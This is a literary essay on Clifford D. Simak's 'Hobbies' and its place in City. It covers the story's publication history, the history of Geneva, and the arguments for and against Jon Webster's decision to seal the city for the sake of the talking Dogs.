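# Clifford D. Simak's "Hobbies": Jon Webster, the sleepers of Geneva and the dogs left free

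## The story and its place in City

"Hobbies" is a science fiction story by the American writer Clifford D. Simak, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in November 1946. Almost all of humanity has left Earth. The five thousand people who remain live in Geneva, the last city, where nobody has any work that needs doing. One of them, Jon Webster, is writing a history of the city. He travels to his family's country house and finds Jenkins, the family's robot servant, looking after the descendants of dogs to whom an earlier Webster gave the power of speech. These Dogs are building a civilization based on the brotherhood of animals, and Jenkins tells Webster that they need human leadership. Webster decides that they will do better with no human influence at all. He returns to Geneva and sets off an old defence mechanism that cuts the city off from the world. He then enters the Sleep, suspended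 animation in a tank with a chosen dream, and does not mean to wake.

Simak later made "Hobbies" the sixth of eight linked tales in his book *City* (1952). The story does not explain how the Dogs came to talk or how Earth came to be empty. The earlier tales do, and a reader needs that background to judge Webster's decision.

### From the magazine to the book

Simak (1904–1988) was a newspaperman, on the staff of the *Minneapolis Star* from 1939, and he wrote fiction in his spare time. Sýkora (2021), in *Post-dog tales about human extinction*, calls the fiction primarily a hobby, so the author of "Hobbies" wrote it as one. His main market was *Astounding*, whose editor, John W. Campbell, shaped much of the science fiction of the period. A bibliography of the books of Gnome Press, the small firm that published *City*, lists in its entry on *City* where each tale first appeared:

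| Tale | Title | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "City" | *Astounding*, May 1944 |
| 2 | "Huddling Place" | *Astounding*, July 1944 |
| 3 | "Census" | *Astounding*, September 1944 |
| 4 | "Desertion" | *Astounding*, November 1944 |
| 5 | "Paradise" | *Astounding*, June 1946 |
| 6 | "Hobbies" | *Astounding*, November 1946 |
| 7 | "Aesop" | *Astounding*, December 1947 |
| 8 | "The Simple Way" | *Fantastic Adventures*, January 1951, as "The Trouble with Ants" |

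Accounts that credit all eight stories to *Astounding* are wrong about the last, which Campbell turned down. The novelist Robert Silverberg, in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* (1995), quotes Simak as recalling that Campbell thought the magazine had run enough of the series. Silverberg adds that other writers suspected Campbell found the ending too hopeless for the human race. A ninth story, "Epilog", appeared in 1973 in a memorial anthology for Campbell. SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* dates the expanded edition of the book to 1981, and many later editions, though not all, include "Epilog".

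Simak seems not to have planned the sequence from the start. Sýkora, drawing on David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, who had access to his journals, reports that Simak submitted "Desertion" in July 1943 and that Campbell at first refused it. It was published only after the three stories that now come before it. Sýkora suggests that Campbell disliked the idea of people willingly giving up their humanity. He may have, but he went on to print "Desertion" and "Paradise", and then "Hobbies", in which a man shuts the remnant of his own species away for the benefit of dogs. This suggests that any objection Campbell had to the theme was not fixed.

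Gnome Press published *City* in 1952 in an edition of 5,000 copies. Simak wrote an Editor's Preface for the book and a Note before each of its eight tales. Their supposed author is a Dog, writing so far in the future that Dog scholars disagree about whether human beings ever existed, and the tales are the legend they are arguing about. In the Preface, families of Dogs tell the stories by the fire. The pups ask what Man is, or what a war is, and the elders can offer only theories. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, picks out some of the scholars' mistakes. They suppose that Dogs invented robots, since robots serve so well as a Dog's hands. They dismiss travel to other planets as fantasy because they believe the stars are lights hanging in the sky.

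The Notes change how "Hobbies" reads. Readers in 1946 finished the story with Jon Webster in his tank and could not know whether the Dogs would make anything of their chance. Readers of the book know from the Preface that the Dogs outlast people and lose all certain memory of them, which is close to what Webster hopes for. The scholars' errors are comic, but they also have a serious side here, since creatures who doubt that Man existed can hardly be imitating him. But Simak wrote the Notes about six years after the story, so they show what he made of it in 1952 and are poor evidence of what he intended in 1946.

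*City* won the International Fantasy Award for 1953, then the leading prize in the field, over Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and C. M. Kornbluth's *Takeoff*. A 1973 Ace paperback calls the book a Hugo winner, which Kelly traces to confusion with the International Fantasy Award. In 2020 the World Science Fiction Convention gave retrospective Hugos for work from 1944. Sýkora credits one of them to the book, but The Hugo Awards' *1945 Retro-Hugo Awards Announced* (2020) lists only its opening story, "City", from the May 1944 *Astounding*, as the winner for best novelette. "Huddling Place" and "Desertion" were finalists for best short story, according to Fancyclopedia's *1945 Best Short Story Retro Hugo*, and lost to Ray Bradbury's "I, Rocket". "Hobbies" appeared two years too late to be eligible.

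### What Simak said about the series

Simak's best-known remark on *City* is that he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war." In the longer version that Silverberg quotes, Simak also calls the series a kind of wish fulfilment, a world with the gentleness and courage that he thought the real one lacked, and says he had to fill it with dogs and robots "because people were not that kind of folks." Silverberg says only that Simak declared this many years afterward, and gives no exact date or source. Fletcher Vredenburgh, who repeats the first sentence of the remark in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, doesn't give them either.

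Other evidence of varying strength supports the same view. Kelly quotes Simak's 1976 introduction to *City*, reprinted in a 2004 edition, on the "horror that men would inflict on one another." Sharp (2023), in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, paraphrases an interview in which Simak said he could not bear the thought of a future dominated by humans, but does not identify the interview. Vredenburgh also says that Silverberg traced "Desertion" to reports of the Holocaust that came out of Europe in 1943, but Silverberg's 1995 introduction contains no such passage, so that link needs a better source.

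In 1953, closer to the time of the stories, Simak gave a speech to library staff in Minneapolis, which is transcribed in Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 16* (2026). Speaking of the field as a whole, he recalls that in the early forties writers turned to civilizations in which war had become impossible, or to worlds that war had destroyed, because the real war "hung heavily over the earth." Elsewhere in the speech he describes a type of science fiction he calls the fictionalized essay, in which an author presents an ethical matter as a story to make the point attractive. He gives no example from his own work there, but "Hobbies" fits the description well, since it has little action and most of it leads up to one man's judgement about what humans owe the dogs.

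All these statements concern the series or the period, and none singles out "Hobbies". Revulsion against killing explains this story less well than its neighbours, because nobody in Geneva is killing anybody. Webster worries about human influence. He fears the "stale breath of man's thinking", in a line that the scholar Robert J. Ewald quotes in the plot summary on Simak Bibliography's *Hobbies* page. Vredenburgh takes the lesson to be that even harmless people are too dangerous to leave near the Dogs. That reading brings the story back toward a protest against war, though Vredenburgh finds the attitude confirmed in the next tale, "Aesop". Silverberg goes further and calls the whole book an excursion into misanthropy. Simak gives that some support when he says outright that people were not good enough for the world he wanted, but he does not explain in these statements why a man in "Hobbies"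 should come to agree with him.

### How the Dogs learned to speak and people left for Jupiter

In "City", the first tale, cheap private aircraft and atomic power let people leave the towns for country estates, and farming without soil means they no longer need farmland. In "Huddling Place", the second, the surgeon Jerome Webster has grown so attached to his estate that he cannot leave it, even to operate on his friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher. Juwain dies with his great work unfinished. Jenkins, the Websters' butler, first appears in this story.

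"Census" introduces the Dogs. Richard Grant, a census taker for the world government, visits the Webster house and meets Nathaniel, the first talking dog. Bruce Webster, a descendant of Jerome, explains the project to Grant. Bruce thinks dogs lack only two things that made human civilization possible, speech and hands. Throat surgery lets them speak, and robots serve as their hands. Bruce also fits the dogs with contact lenses to improve their sight. Nathaniel's descendants inherit the ability to speak, although in reality surgical changes are not inherited. Kelly notes the echo of Lamarck, the naturalist who held that offspring inherit what their parents acquire in life. Silverberg thinks that Simak and Campbell both surely knew the idea was disreputable.

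Bruce Webster's motive matters more to "Hobbies" than his method. He loves dogs, and he wants humanity to have the company of a second intelligent race that will think in its own way and notice what people miss. A dog that merely copied human thought would defeat the purpose. Bruce wants the Dogs to be both different from humans and companions to them, and he sees no conflict between these aims. Many generations later, Jon Webster does see a conflict, and he gives up the companionship so that the Dogs can go on thinking in their own way.

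"Census" also has a different kind of maker, Joe, a highly intelligent mutant who lives in the hills. For amusement, he has started an ant colony developing industry, with carts and smoking chimneys. When Grant shows him a fragment of Juwain's unfinished philosophy, Joe sees the error at once but refuses to say what it is.

"Desertion" is set on Jupiter, where people have built domes but cannot survive outside them, under a pressure of fifteen thousand pounds per square inch. A machine called a converter can turn a human being into a Loper, the most intelligent of the native animals. Kent Fowler, who runs the station, has sent out five men in this form, and none has come back. He then goes himself, with his old dog Towser. As Lopers, the two can speak mind to mind, and they find the deadly storm outside the dome beautiful. Their thinking is quicker and reaches further than it ever did on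 Earth. Fowler realizes that the missing men did not want to return. He and Towser decide to remain Lopers too, rather than become a man and a dog again.

After five years Fowler does go back, in "Paradise", because he feels that other people should know what he has found. He can tell them that life as a Loper is bliss, but words cannot convey the experience, and nobody has reason to believe him. Joe solves this problem, again as a sort of game, by releasing Juwain's philosophy, which the mutants have stolen and finished. Juwainism, as the later story calls it, lets one person fully grasp what another thinks and feels. It differs from telepathy, which the mutants already have, and Joe says that it "won't necessarily make you agree with that viewpoint". The mutants spread the skill with a kaleidoscope-like device that alters the mind of anyone who looks into it.

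Tyler Webster, who chairs the World Committee, sees that once people can take in Fowler's report as Fowler means it, most of them will go to Jupiter and human history on Earth will end. He could prevent this by killing Fowler, but no human being has killed another for 125 years, and Tyler refuses to do so even with the species at stake. Sýkora reads this as the victory of a moral rule over a calculation of consequences, and points out that this is the second time the fate of humanity has rested on one member of the family. The first was Jerome, who was unable to act. In "Hobbies" the choice falls to a third Webster, Jon, who does act.

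Most of humanity then leaves, with an unusually good understanding of what it is choosing, so the exodus is hard to call a mistake or a deception. If Juwainism was open to everyone, the people who stayed on Earth presumably knew what Fowler knew and chose not to go. Their descendants in Geneva still have Juwainism, and Ewald partly blames it for their loss of purpose.

Summaries disagree about how long they have had it. Ewald puts "Hobbies" a thousand years after the previous tale, Vredenburgh says centuries, and EBSCO's plot summary gives almost two millennia. Ewald also makes Jenkins two thousand years old, which is hard to reconcile with a thousand-year gap. Jenkins is already serving the family in "Huddling Place", and "Paradise" appears to follow that story by a few generations, so a robot of that age would put "Hobbies" nearer to the longest of the three estimates. By any of these estimates,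 the exodus happened long before Jon Webster's time.

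## Why the last people of Geneva choose the Sleep

Jon Webster speaks of ten wasted centuries since the move to Jupiter, which supports the estimate that about a thousand years have passed. Jenkins can still be two thousand years old, because the house he serves is already nearly a thousand years old in "Paradise". Nobody in Geneva remembers when Earth was full of people, and the city's people have had many generations to find something to do.

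In a book that he expects nobody to read, Webster explains why they have not found it. The book is a study of how the city developed, and he has spent twenty years in old archives preparing it. He wants it to contain only facts, with no heroes or legends. He writes by wearing a helmet that passes his thoughts to a typing machine. During the story he drafts chapter twenty-six, on what became of the people who did not go to Jupiter.

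### What five thousand people inherited

The chapter begins with the machines, which robots went on tending after the exodus, so output did not fall when the population did. Goods meant for millions now belonged to five thousand people. Webster writes that they either stayed or were left behind, and he doesn't settle which. He focuses on the ratio of goods to people. Where anyone can take anything, private property means very little and nobody has a reason to steal. Violence had almost disappeared before the exodus, and with no quarrels over goods either, a government had nothing left to prevent. Money also lost its use, since people could have whatever they asked for.

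He then argues that people who escape economic pressure also escape social pressure. Religion, which had been declining for centuries, disappeared. Tradition and the need for a provider or protector had held the family together. Once that need was gone, men and women lived together as long as it suited them and then parted. Children usually take their mother's surname. Webster did too, until his mother suggested changing it to please his father, who had no other son.

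Little of this sounds harmful until the second half of the chapter. The people of Geneva briefly tried to carry on humanity's old projects, but Webster thinks they were too few and lacked both the technical skill and the incentive. They also lived among the works of a far larger population, which made their own efforts look small. Juwainism made things worse by obliging them to be sincere, so they could not help seeing how futile their attempts were. Webster believes that people attempting something nearly impossible need a false courage that ignores the obstacles, and Juwainism prevented this. They gave up and, since life was comfortable, set about enjoying it. "Human achievement became a zero factor and human life a senseless paradise," Webster concludes, a line Vredenburgh quotes in Black Gate.

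Lying awake at the family house some time later, Webster thinks through the same history again and adds a stage missing from his draft. The first people left on Earth could not match their ancestors, so they glorified them. They became a race of historians who treasured every scrap of fact about the past, until they grew bored and saw themselves as the dregs of humanity. They took about a generation to get over the shame and turn to other amusements. History was therefore Geneva's first hobby, and Webster has returned to it centuries after everyone else gave it up.

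### Randall's rooms, Ballantree's drinks and Sara's paintings

Randall goes about the city with a troop of robots, begging his neighbours to let him remodel their houses. He has built a room that simulates Mars for Quentin, a neighbour, and a beach behind a door in Webster's house. Mirrors make the beach seem to run from horizon to horizon, fans blow across a bed of salt to scent the air, and pumps drive the waves. Webster can switch the artificial sun to a moon. Ballantree invents drinks. When the robot Oscar reports that Sara, Webster's former partner, has brought a jug of Ballantree's latest, Webster hopes it isn't poison, and Oscar says he has been watching her drink it and she still seems well.

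Sara paints realistically, but taste in Geneva now favours impressionism, which she describes as blobs of colour, and nobody wanted her last three pictures. This suggests that people there still follow fashions and judge one another's work, even though nothing depends on their judgement. Webster would be delighted if one person asked for a copy of his book, and would deliver it himself. Juwainism does not help him. Joe warned that it would not necessarily produce agreement, and in Geneva it does not produce interest either. Webster could go from house to house explaining where humanity is heading, and everyone would understand him completely, but he expects that they would put the knowledge aside for later and never return to it.

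### Sara's farewell on the beach

Sara has not visited for a long time. She and Webster have a grown son, Tom, and Webster is nearly sixty. Under Randall's palm trees, he tells her that the room frightens him because everything in it is an illusion, and illusion is all that any of them has. There is no real work and nowhere to go. Some day, he says, one of them will have to face the truth and start again. Sara then tells him that she is going to take the Sleep and has come to say goodbye.

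Webster is horrified, and at first supposes that Sara is choosing the Sleep because nobody wants her pictures. She answers that her reason is the one he has just described, that she knows her life is an illusion and cannot forget it. He objects that the Sleep is an illusion too. Sara agrees, but says that the sleeper does not know it. The dream seems real, more natural than waking life, and the sleeper has no fears or inhibitions except those chosen in advance.

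Sara has heard how the Sleep works at the Temple, a building on a hill in the city where robots look after the sleepers. They keep a large stock of sample dreams and will blend several to a client's taste. The client also chooses how long to sleep, and Sara has chosen two hundred years. A helmet will supply her dream while she lies in a tank of fluid. People who only want time to pass can sleep without a dream. When the term ends, the Temple adjusts sleepers to the way of life they wake to, so that they feel almost as if they had always lived that way. Sara offers to have the place next to hers reserved for Webster if he will find out the date she is to wake.

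Her answer adequately meets Webster's objection as he puts it. They both already live among imitations and are tormented by knowing it, so a dream that removed this knowledge would end the torment. Her answer would not satisfy someone who minds being deceived even if he never finds out. Webster may be such a person, since he asks for no dream when he takes the Sleep himself.

Webster's stronger objection is that Sara will not wake to the better age she hopes for, because people who hide in the Sleep will never improve anything. One sleeper does the city little harm, but if everybody waits for better times, nobody is awake to bring them about. The adjustment on waking weakens Sara's hope further, as it would presumably make her feel just as much at home in a worse age. She sinks back in her chair without replying, and Webster, ashamed, apologizes. He says he will not try to dissuade her, and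 reflects that a man might once have argued the point, but Juwainism put an end to foolish quarrels and to a good deal else. He suggests that she could come back to him, but she tells him that too many years have gone by.

That evening Webster wonders what dream Sara has picked. He had wanted to ask her but had not dared, because people don't ask about that. Their reticence is strange in a city where anyone can fully understand what another person feels.

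Readers disagree about how many people have already taken the Sleep, as Sara does. Vredenburgh writes that most of the five thousand have retreated into the tanks, and Sharp that many have. HILOBROW's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (13)* describes hibernation as what awaits those who choose to stay on Earth, which cannot be right, since Webster, Randall and Ballantree are awake. The Sleep is plainly an established custom in Geneva, but Simak gives no count of the sleepers. The figure of five thousand comes from Webster's draft, where it covers both the people whom the exodus left behind and, apparently, those of his own day. Early in the story, Webster thinks of human history as having dwindled to a few hundred lives. If he means the people still awake, Vredenburgh's "most" is correct, but Webster may only be speaking loosely. His street is deserted on a fine spring morning, yet when he seals the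 city he hears hurried footsteps outside and pictures people running out to see what has happened.

### Which of Webster's causes does the work

Webster blames abundance, small numbers, enforced honesty and the loss of the family, without weighing them against each other. Small numbers are the easiest explanation to check. A population that grows by one per cent a year multiplies about twenty thousand times in a thousand years, so five thousand people with unlimited food and an empty planet could have become more than a hundred million. Being few explains why the first generation lost heart, but not why Geneva is still small, unless people there did not want many children. That reluctance is older than the exodus. Sharp points to a low birth rate and a falling population as early as "Census".

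Geneva also had enough labor. When people left for Jupiter, they abandoned robots all over the Earth, and these now live in camps and build machines. By the time of "Aesop" they have built starships, and the five thousand could presumably have had them do so earlier. After a thousand years that chance may have gone. The first generation stopped trying, and its descendants no longer know how. Webster thinks their minds have gone slack, and Simak writes that the typical inhabitant "lived from one day to the next without any shining goal."

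Jon Webster overstates the case against Juwainism. In "Paradise", Tyler Webster expected it to speed up human progress enormously, because people who fully understood one another could pool their ideas instead of wasting time on argument. An honest view of a task discourages people only if the task is beyond them, so Juwainism seems to have deepened a despair that had other sources. Jon also contradicts himself. He writes in his draft that Juwainism forces people to admit that their efforts are futile, but lying awake at the family house, he thinks that they hid behind a screen of words and that Juwainism helped them do it. Perhaps people who felt each other's disappointment so exactly were also quick to accept each other's excuses, but he never reconciles the two accounts.

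Jon Webster calls the break-up of families the root of it all, then thinks that if he and Sara had stayed together he would have something to live for. He is lonely and has just lost her for good, so there is some reason to doubt his ranking of the causes. "Huddling Place" also counts against his claim. Jerome Webster had a son and an ancestral home, and his attachment to that home kept him from saving Juwain.

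Abundance is the best candidate, but wealth alone doesn't explain the choice. The people of "Paradise" were already rich and at peace, and they were still preparing an expedition to Centauri and running biological experiments on Pluto. But they also had trade and a government, and they depended on one another's work. In Geneva robots supply everything, and nobody needs anything that another person makes. The few people Simak shows there fit this explanation. Randall had a wonderful time building the beach, and people drink Ballantree's drinks. The unhappy ones are the two whose work reaches nobody. This is thin evidence, especially since we see Geneva almost entirely through Webster's eyes, but it agrees with Silverberg's reading of *City* as a book about the loss of community in a world that technology has altered. Joe, the mutant, lives without community and doesn't miss it, because he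 doesn't want anyone's approval. The people of Geneva don't need one another either, but they still have the ordinary human wish to be wanted.

In the Note Simak later placed before the story, a Dog scholar named Rover draws a grander moral, that no culture can survive without a large purpose and some natural stability. The backwoods settlers of "Census" make this doubtful. Robots took over their old work, and they now hunt and farm on a small scale, with no large purpose. Yet Sharp stresses that they are contented and that their faces show no worry. They do have work that somebody must do if they are to eat.

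Tom has apparently gone looking for the same thing. He seldom comes into the city. He and some friends live in the woods with a bag of salt and bows and arrows, eating what they can catch. Sara reports that he is lean and strong, and that he says he is learning things. He grew up with Geneva's abundance and Juwainism, yet he is neither idle nor asleep. Webster has just said on the beach that somebody will have to start again from the beginning, but he does not connect this with Sara's description of Tom, who seems to be doing so.

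Webster thinks of Tom again at the family house, when he imagines his ancestors' contempt for him as the last of the line. He protests that he has a son, but then decides that Tom's life is one more hobby, alongside the drinks, the paintings, the remodelled rooms and Webster's own book. He ends the list with the Sleep, a way to escape a dull life by dreaming for two hundred years. His test for a hobby is that it is artificial and a person could drop it at any moment without anybody noticing. Tom's life fits that description as long as he can walk home to a meal that robots have cooked, which he can do until his father seals the city with Tom outside. But the test is severe, since much art and scholarship in any age would also count as hobbies. Webster has not seen his son for a long time, and he judges Tom's life without asking what Tom has learned.

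## Jon Webster's case for sealing the city

Jon Webster finds the device that can seal Geneva before he has any reason to use it. On the day of Sara's visit, he checks the last fact he needs for his history by going to a vault that an old map shows beneath the Solar Administration building, which once housed the government of the whole solar system. In *Ciudad*, the Spanish edition of *City*, Simak describes a small bare room, thick with dust, where one lamp glows over a panel with a switch, a wheel and half a dozen knobs. The map labels the place as a defence but gives no instructions. Webster supposes that the World Committee built it about a thousand years earlier, when people still remembered war and thought it might return, and that nobody ever needed it. He reaches for the switch, then draws back his hand. Later, on the beach, he tells Sara that he could find out what the device does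 but lacks the energy.

Sara also unintentionally leads him to the family house. Years before, she painted it for him using a viewer, a machine that shows distant places. She saw dogs and robots there but left them out because only the house interested her. On the evening after she says goodbye, Webster looks at the painting over his fireplace and remembers family legends about a robot called Jenkins and an ancestor who worked with dogs. He searches his desk for the guide to the viewer and calls the house, the first call Jenkins has received in almost a thousand years. Jenkins recognizes him at once as a Webster by his face, and admits that he has been lonely.

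### The Dogs at Webster House

The brotherhood of animals is still only an aim when Webster arrives. The Dogs keep herds for milk and meat, and Jenkins plans to give them a week or two of raccoon hunting in the autumn because he thinks they need the rest. But they have begun to befriend wild animals. In the opening scene, a small black dog named Ebenezer chases a rabbit for fun, and the rabbit, which knows the game, runs straight into a wolf. The wolf, whose pack the Dogs fed the winter before, kills the rabbit, lays the body in front of Ebenezer and touches noses with him before taking it back. When Jenkins hears of this, he recommends that the Dogs' Council excuse Ebenezer from his lessons so that he can get to know the wolf.

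Ebenezer should have been listening for Cobblies at the time. He later explains them to Webster in words Jenkins taught him, saying that the world is like one room in a very large house. A dog can hear things moving and thinking in the other rooms, but nobody can find the doors. Webster says Ebenezer is talking about dimensions, a word the dog does not know.

Webster and Ebenezer meet because Ebenezer disobeys Jenkins and creeps into the study to see the visitor. Ebenezer believes God has come and is too overwhelmed to stand, so Webster picks him up and holds him on his lap, which nobody has done before. Later Ebenezer notices Webster rubbing the back of his hand and learns that he has warts. He passes his muzzle over them and they vanish. Lying in bed, Webster decides that this was no accident, because Ebenezer never doubted that it would work. He thinks the power may come from the Cobblies,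 and wonders whether the people who once claimed to charm warts away had been listening to them too.

### Jenkins asks for human leadership

Jenkins, delighted to be working for the family again, comes upstairs one night to ask whether Webster would like anything. Webster wants to talk about the Dogs. Jenkins says that they work hard but have nobody, since he is only a kind of mentor. He says they still need people, as they have for thousands of years. They have no gift for machinery, but he believes they may master what people used to call ghosts, much as people mastered metals. He also describes the robots in the camps, whom he calls wild, and admits that he doesn't know why they build machines. The Dogs keep watch on these robots and on the mutants, who stay in their castles.

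Webster first thinks that it is time for people to get involved again. When he laments the ten wasted centuries, Jenkins kindly calls them a rest and says that people can now come back. Jenkins describes the Dogs' civilization as gentler than the human one but not very practical, with few real goals and little technology. He calls their work a groping after truth "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance." Jenkins is listing the Dogs' weaknesses to show that they need help, although Mark R. Kelly, who quotes part of the speech in Black Gate, takes this line as a sign that they are the superior species. Webster takes the same facts about the Dogs as a reason to keep people away.

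Webster asks whether people would lead the Dogs well, and Jenkins says it is hard to know. Webster then describes his fear that people might dismiss the Dogs' pursuits as impractical, collect the wild robots and use their skills to bring back the old human world, with dogs and robots under them. Jenkins sees no harm in this. He says that dogs and robots were servants before, and that people are wise and know best. Webster thanks him, closes his eyes and knows what he has to do.

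He does not tell Jenkins what that is. In "Aesop", the next tale, Jenkins remembers Webster telling him that night not to interfere with the Dogs, but Webster never says this in "Hobbies". He may have said it after the scene ends, or Jenkins, who has to work out for himself who closed the city, may have come to remember Webster's silence as advice.

### The vault and the Temple

Back in Geneva, Webster burns the map and his notebooks and goes down to the vault, where his footprints still show in the dust. He reasons that a barrier strong enough to keep every enemy out will probably also keep the defenders in. He throws the switch, hears machinery start far below and turns the wheel until the needles on the dials reach their stops. When he comes up to the street, a grey, metallic surface covers the sky and the street lamps have come on. Until this moment Geneva has had open sky and sunshine,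 though Fletcher Vredenburgh, in Black Gate, calls it a domed city.

Webster believes nobody will find the vault without the notebooks. People a thousand years earlier could have solved the puzzle from the smallest clue. Their descendants have lost that ability but still believe that only their own species matters. He concedes that if they do get out, they will have earned the right to rule the world again.

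At the Temple, the robots show Webster where Sara lies and the place she reserved beside her. He refuses a dream, and when the robot asks how long he wants to sleep, he suggests forever. He has rejected a thousand years because he might wake, regret what he did and go down to the vault to undo it.

### The argument in steps

Webster never sets out his reasons in order. He gives some of them in the bedroom and others at his fireplace and in the Temple, and together they make this argument:

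1. The Dogs are following a path that people passed by, and it may lead to a better civilization than the human one.
2. The Dogs revere people and would defer to them.
3. Even kindly guidance would turn the Dogs toward human ways.
4. No promise or rule would keep people from guiding the Dogs for good.
5. So only complete and permanent separation gives the Dogs their chance.

Webster never states the point about promises, but his request to sleep forever implies it, since he does not trust even himself. The cure of the warts is slight evidence that a whole civilization will succeed, but it may be enough to support his claim, which is only that the Dogs deserve a chance. There is much stronger evidence of their reverence in Ebenezer's behaviour and Jenkins's cheerful answer about servants.

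Webster himself provides the best evidence that kindly guidance would change the Dogs, although he doesn't seem to notice it. Within minutes of meeting Ebenezer, he has replaced the image of a house and its rooms with the concept of dimensions. He approves of how Jenkins teaches, and thinks the Dogs should learn the simple idea first and the proper scientific terms later. He likes Ebenezer and means him no harm, but he is already fitting the Dog's experience to human physics.

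Juwainism may not remove the danger, because it doesn't seem to work on Dogs. Joe, the mutant who released it, says in a passage that Sýkora quotes that its users have to "accept the validity of another man's ideas and knowledge." People with that ability should not laugh at the Cobblies. But Webster, who can understand any human being completely, misunderstands Ebenezer even when the dog speaks plainly. When Ebenezer says that he likes it here, he means Webster's lap, and Webster thinks he means the house.

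Critics describe Webster's motive differently. Robert J. Ewald writes in his summary on Simak Bibliography that Webster decides his species is no longer worthy to lead the Dogs, while Vredenburgh stresses that people are dangerous. Coats (2019), in *City by Clifford D. Simak*, says more simply that Webster wants the Dogs to develop unhindered. Webster does think badly of humanity, but Coats's version fits his argument best, because the argument doesn't depend on that opinion. A brilliant and generous people would probably influence the Dogs even more than the bored residents of Geneva would.

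Bruce Webster had hoped that humans and dogs would live as partners. He believed that dogs lacked only speech and hands. If he was right, giving them both should have made them equals. A thousand years later the Dogs have both, but Ebenezer still takes the first man he meets for God. Bruce had not allowed for the habits of devotion dogs had formed over thousands of years with people.

However, Jon Webster barely tests the partnership. He stays at the house for only a few nights, and Ebenezer, despite his awe, is soon chatting to him about rabbits. Daily contact might have worn the reverence away. The best reply is that if it hadn't, nobody could have undone the human influence on the dogs.

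### The people shut inside

Ewald, Kelly, Vredenburgh and Coats all report the sealing without disputing it, and none of them asks whether the residents of Geneva should have had a say. Nobody there agreed to live behind a barrier. Webster could easily have put the case to them, since Juwainism would have let them all understand his reasons. He presumably keeps quiet because one determined opponent could stop him, but that does not excuse the secrecy.

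In Webster's defence, the residents lose little that they were using. By his account they have not left the city for centuries, and they keep their food, their robots and the Sleep. But as he listens to people running in the street, he imagines that they are furious at being kept from places they never visited, and he smiles. So he knows that a freedom can matter to people who do not use it. Sleepers such as Sara also lose something, because they will now wake in a closed city.

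The loss looks larger given why Geneva's people are idle. Nobody needs anything they make, yet at Webster House Jenkins tells Webster that the Dogs and robots need people. Webster has found work that somebody wants done, and he makes sure that no one in the city can ever do it. But the story also supports a strong reply, which is that people who badly want to be needed would have a reason to keep the Dogs dependent. Jenkins is already an example, since he would gladly see the Dogs become servants if he could have a master again.

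Tyler Webster also distrusted the public, and told Fowler in "Paradise" that people would think of themselves and not of the race. But he spared Fowler, which left the choice to them. Jon kills nobody either, but he decides for five thousand people. In the Note before "Hobbies", the Dog editor praises the human character for a noble end, in which he gains a kind of divinity through self-sacrifice. The editor doesn't mention the other people whose future Jon gives up along with his own.

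### Dogs who want their people back

Webster doesn't consult the Dogs either, and the only one who speaks for them asks for the opposite of what he does. None of the four critics presses this point. Webster could answer that a creature bred for devotion will ask for a master, so the request doesn't prove it would be better off with one. There is some truth in this, but it is unfair as a general rule, because if every request for human company is put down to breeding, the Dogs can never say anything that would change Webster's mind.

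Jenkins's private thoughts give Webster's case better support. He tells Webster that the Dogs are building their civilization too slowly, but earlier the same spring, while watching over Ebenezer, he worries that they have come too far too fast. Ebenezer has the same worry in the woods. Jenkins also reflects that the Dogs' dream may be better than the dreams of men, because it will lack their mechanical cruelty. So he privately doubts the main practical reason he gives for human leadership. Webster cannot know this, but it suggests that Jenkins makes his plea in large part because he is lonely.

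Sýkora's reading supports another objection to Webster, although Sýkora doesn't make it himself. He calls the Dogs "post-dogs", creatures that human surgery and robot hands have made into something new, with a mission to continue humanity's dream on Earth. If he is right, Webster is too late to keep human thinking away from them. Much in the story supports this view. Richard Grant, the census taker, told Nathaniel that the Dogs should carry on as if they were men, and they have handed down his message for ten centuries. They read the old books in the study. They are taming wolves by feeding them through the winter, and people may have first tamed the ancestors of dogs in much this way.

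Still, human influence is a matter of degree, and the Dogs can go further in their own direction if nobody adds to what they have already absorbed. Jenkins notes that dogs knew of things like the Cobblies before they could talk, so this sense does not come from surgery. On this argument, the Dogs still have a chance of their own, but their civilization cannot be free of human influence. Webster more or less admits this when he tells Ebenezer that a Webster, meaning Jenkins, has been at the house all along, and he leaves Jenkins there.

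He also expects the Dogs to keep telling stories in which man is a god, and he is content with that because a god can do no wrong. This is odd, since he fears their reverence. He may think an absent god is harmless because it gives no orders, though worshippers can still imitate one. It is also strange that a historian who wanted only facts burns his notes and leaves the Dogs with the legend.

### Whether Webster is fit to decide

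Webster makes up his mind at a bad time, soon after losing Sara and dismissing his life's work as a hobby. In a single conversation he goes from wanting people to take part in the world again to wanting them out of it. If he no longer wants a future for himself, he may find it too easy to give up everyone else's.

Webster's low spirits do not make his argument wrong. Jenkins really is willing to see the Dogs serve again, and that would worry a happier man too. But Webster's mood may explain why he goes straight to the most drastic remedy. He could have closed the city for a few centuries and left instructions for opening it, or told Jenkins to turn visitors away. The only alternative he considers is a limit on his own Sleep, and he rejects it.

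Webster thinks the people he shuts in have minds too slack to find a hidden room in their own city, yet he fears that they would take over the world. They would not need much ability to do so, because the Dogs would obey them out of reverence and the robots could supply the technical skill.

### Tom and his friends

Simak raises the most damaging objection through Jenkins, who reflects in "Aesop" that Jon Webster thought he was locking up the human race but forgot his own son. Tom and a small band of friends had gone out that morning with their bows and arrows. Webster thinks of Tom on the beach and at the family house, but not in the vault or afterward.

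Other beings with human origins, including the mutants and the wild robots, are also outside the barrier. They weaken the argument less, because the mutants do not want to lead anyone and the Dogs do not worship them. Tom is an ordinary human being, and any Dog who met him would presumably feel what Ebenezer felt. He also lives by hunting, which the Dogs hope to end.

A defender of Webster could point out that the band is tiny, has no robots and lives across an ocean from Webster House. It is much less likely than Geneva to take charge of the Dogs in the near future. Webster also thinks that anyone who gets out of the city has earned the right to the world, which favors Tom, who was already out. But Webster's plan depends on complete separation, and a few families can become many over the centuries. The Dogs eventually find the descendants of Tom's band, and Coats lists those descendants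 among the reasons killing returns to the world.

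## Jenkins as steward and the test of Webster's decision

Jon Webster's separation of humans and Dogs lasted about a thousand years. The descendants of Tom's band lived as cave people in Europe until Jenkins and the Dogs found them and brought them to Webster House. "Aesop" takes place when Jenkins is seven thousand years old, roughly five thousand years after the sealing of Geneva, so humans have lived among the Dogs again for some four thousand years. The humans number only a few hundred, and Jenkins has decided what they and the Dogs may know about each other.

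### What Jenkins hides and what he leaves alone

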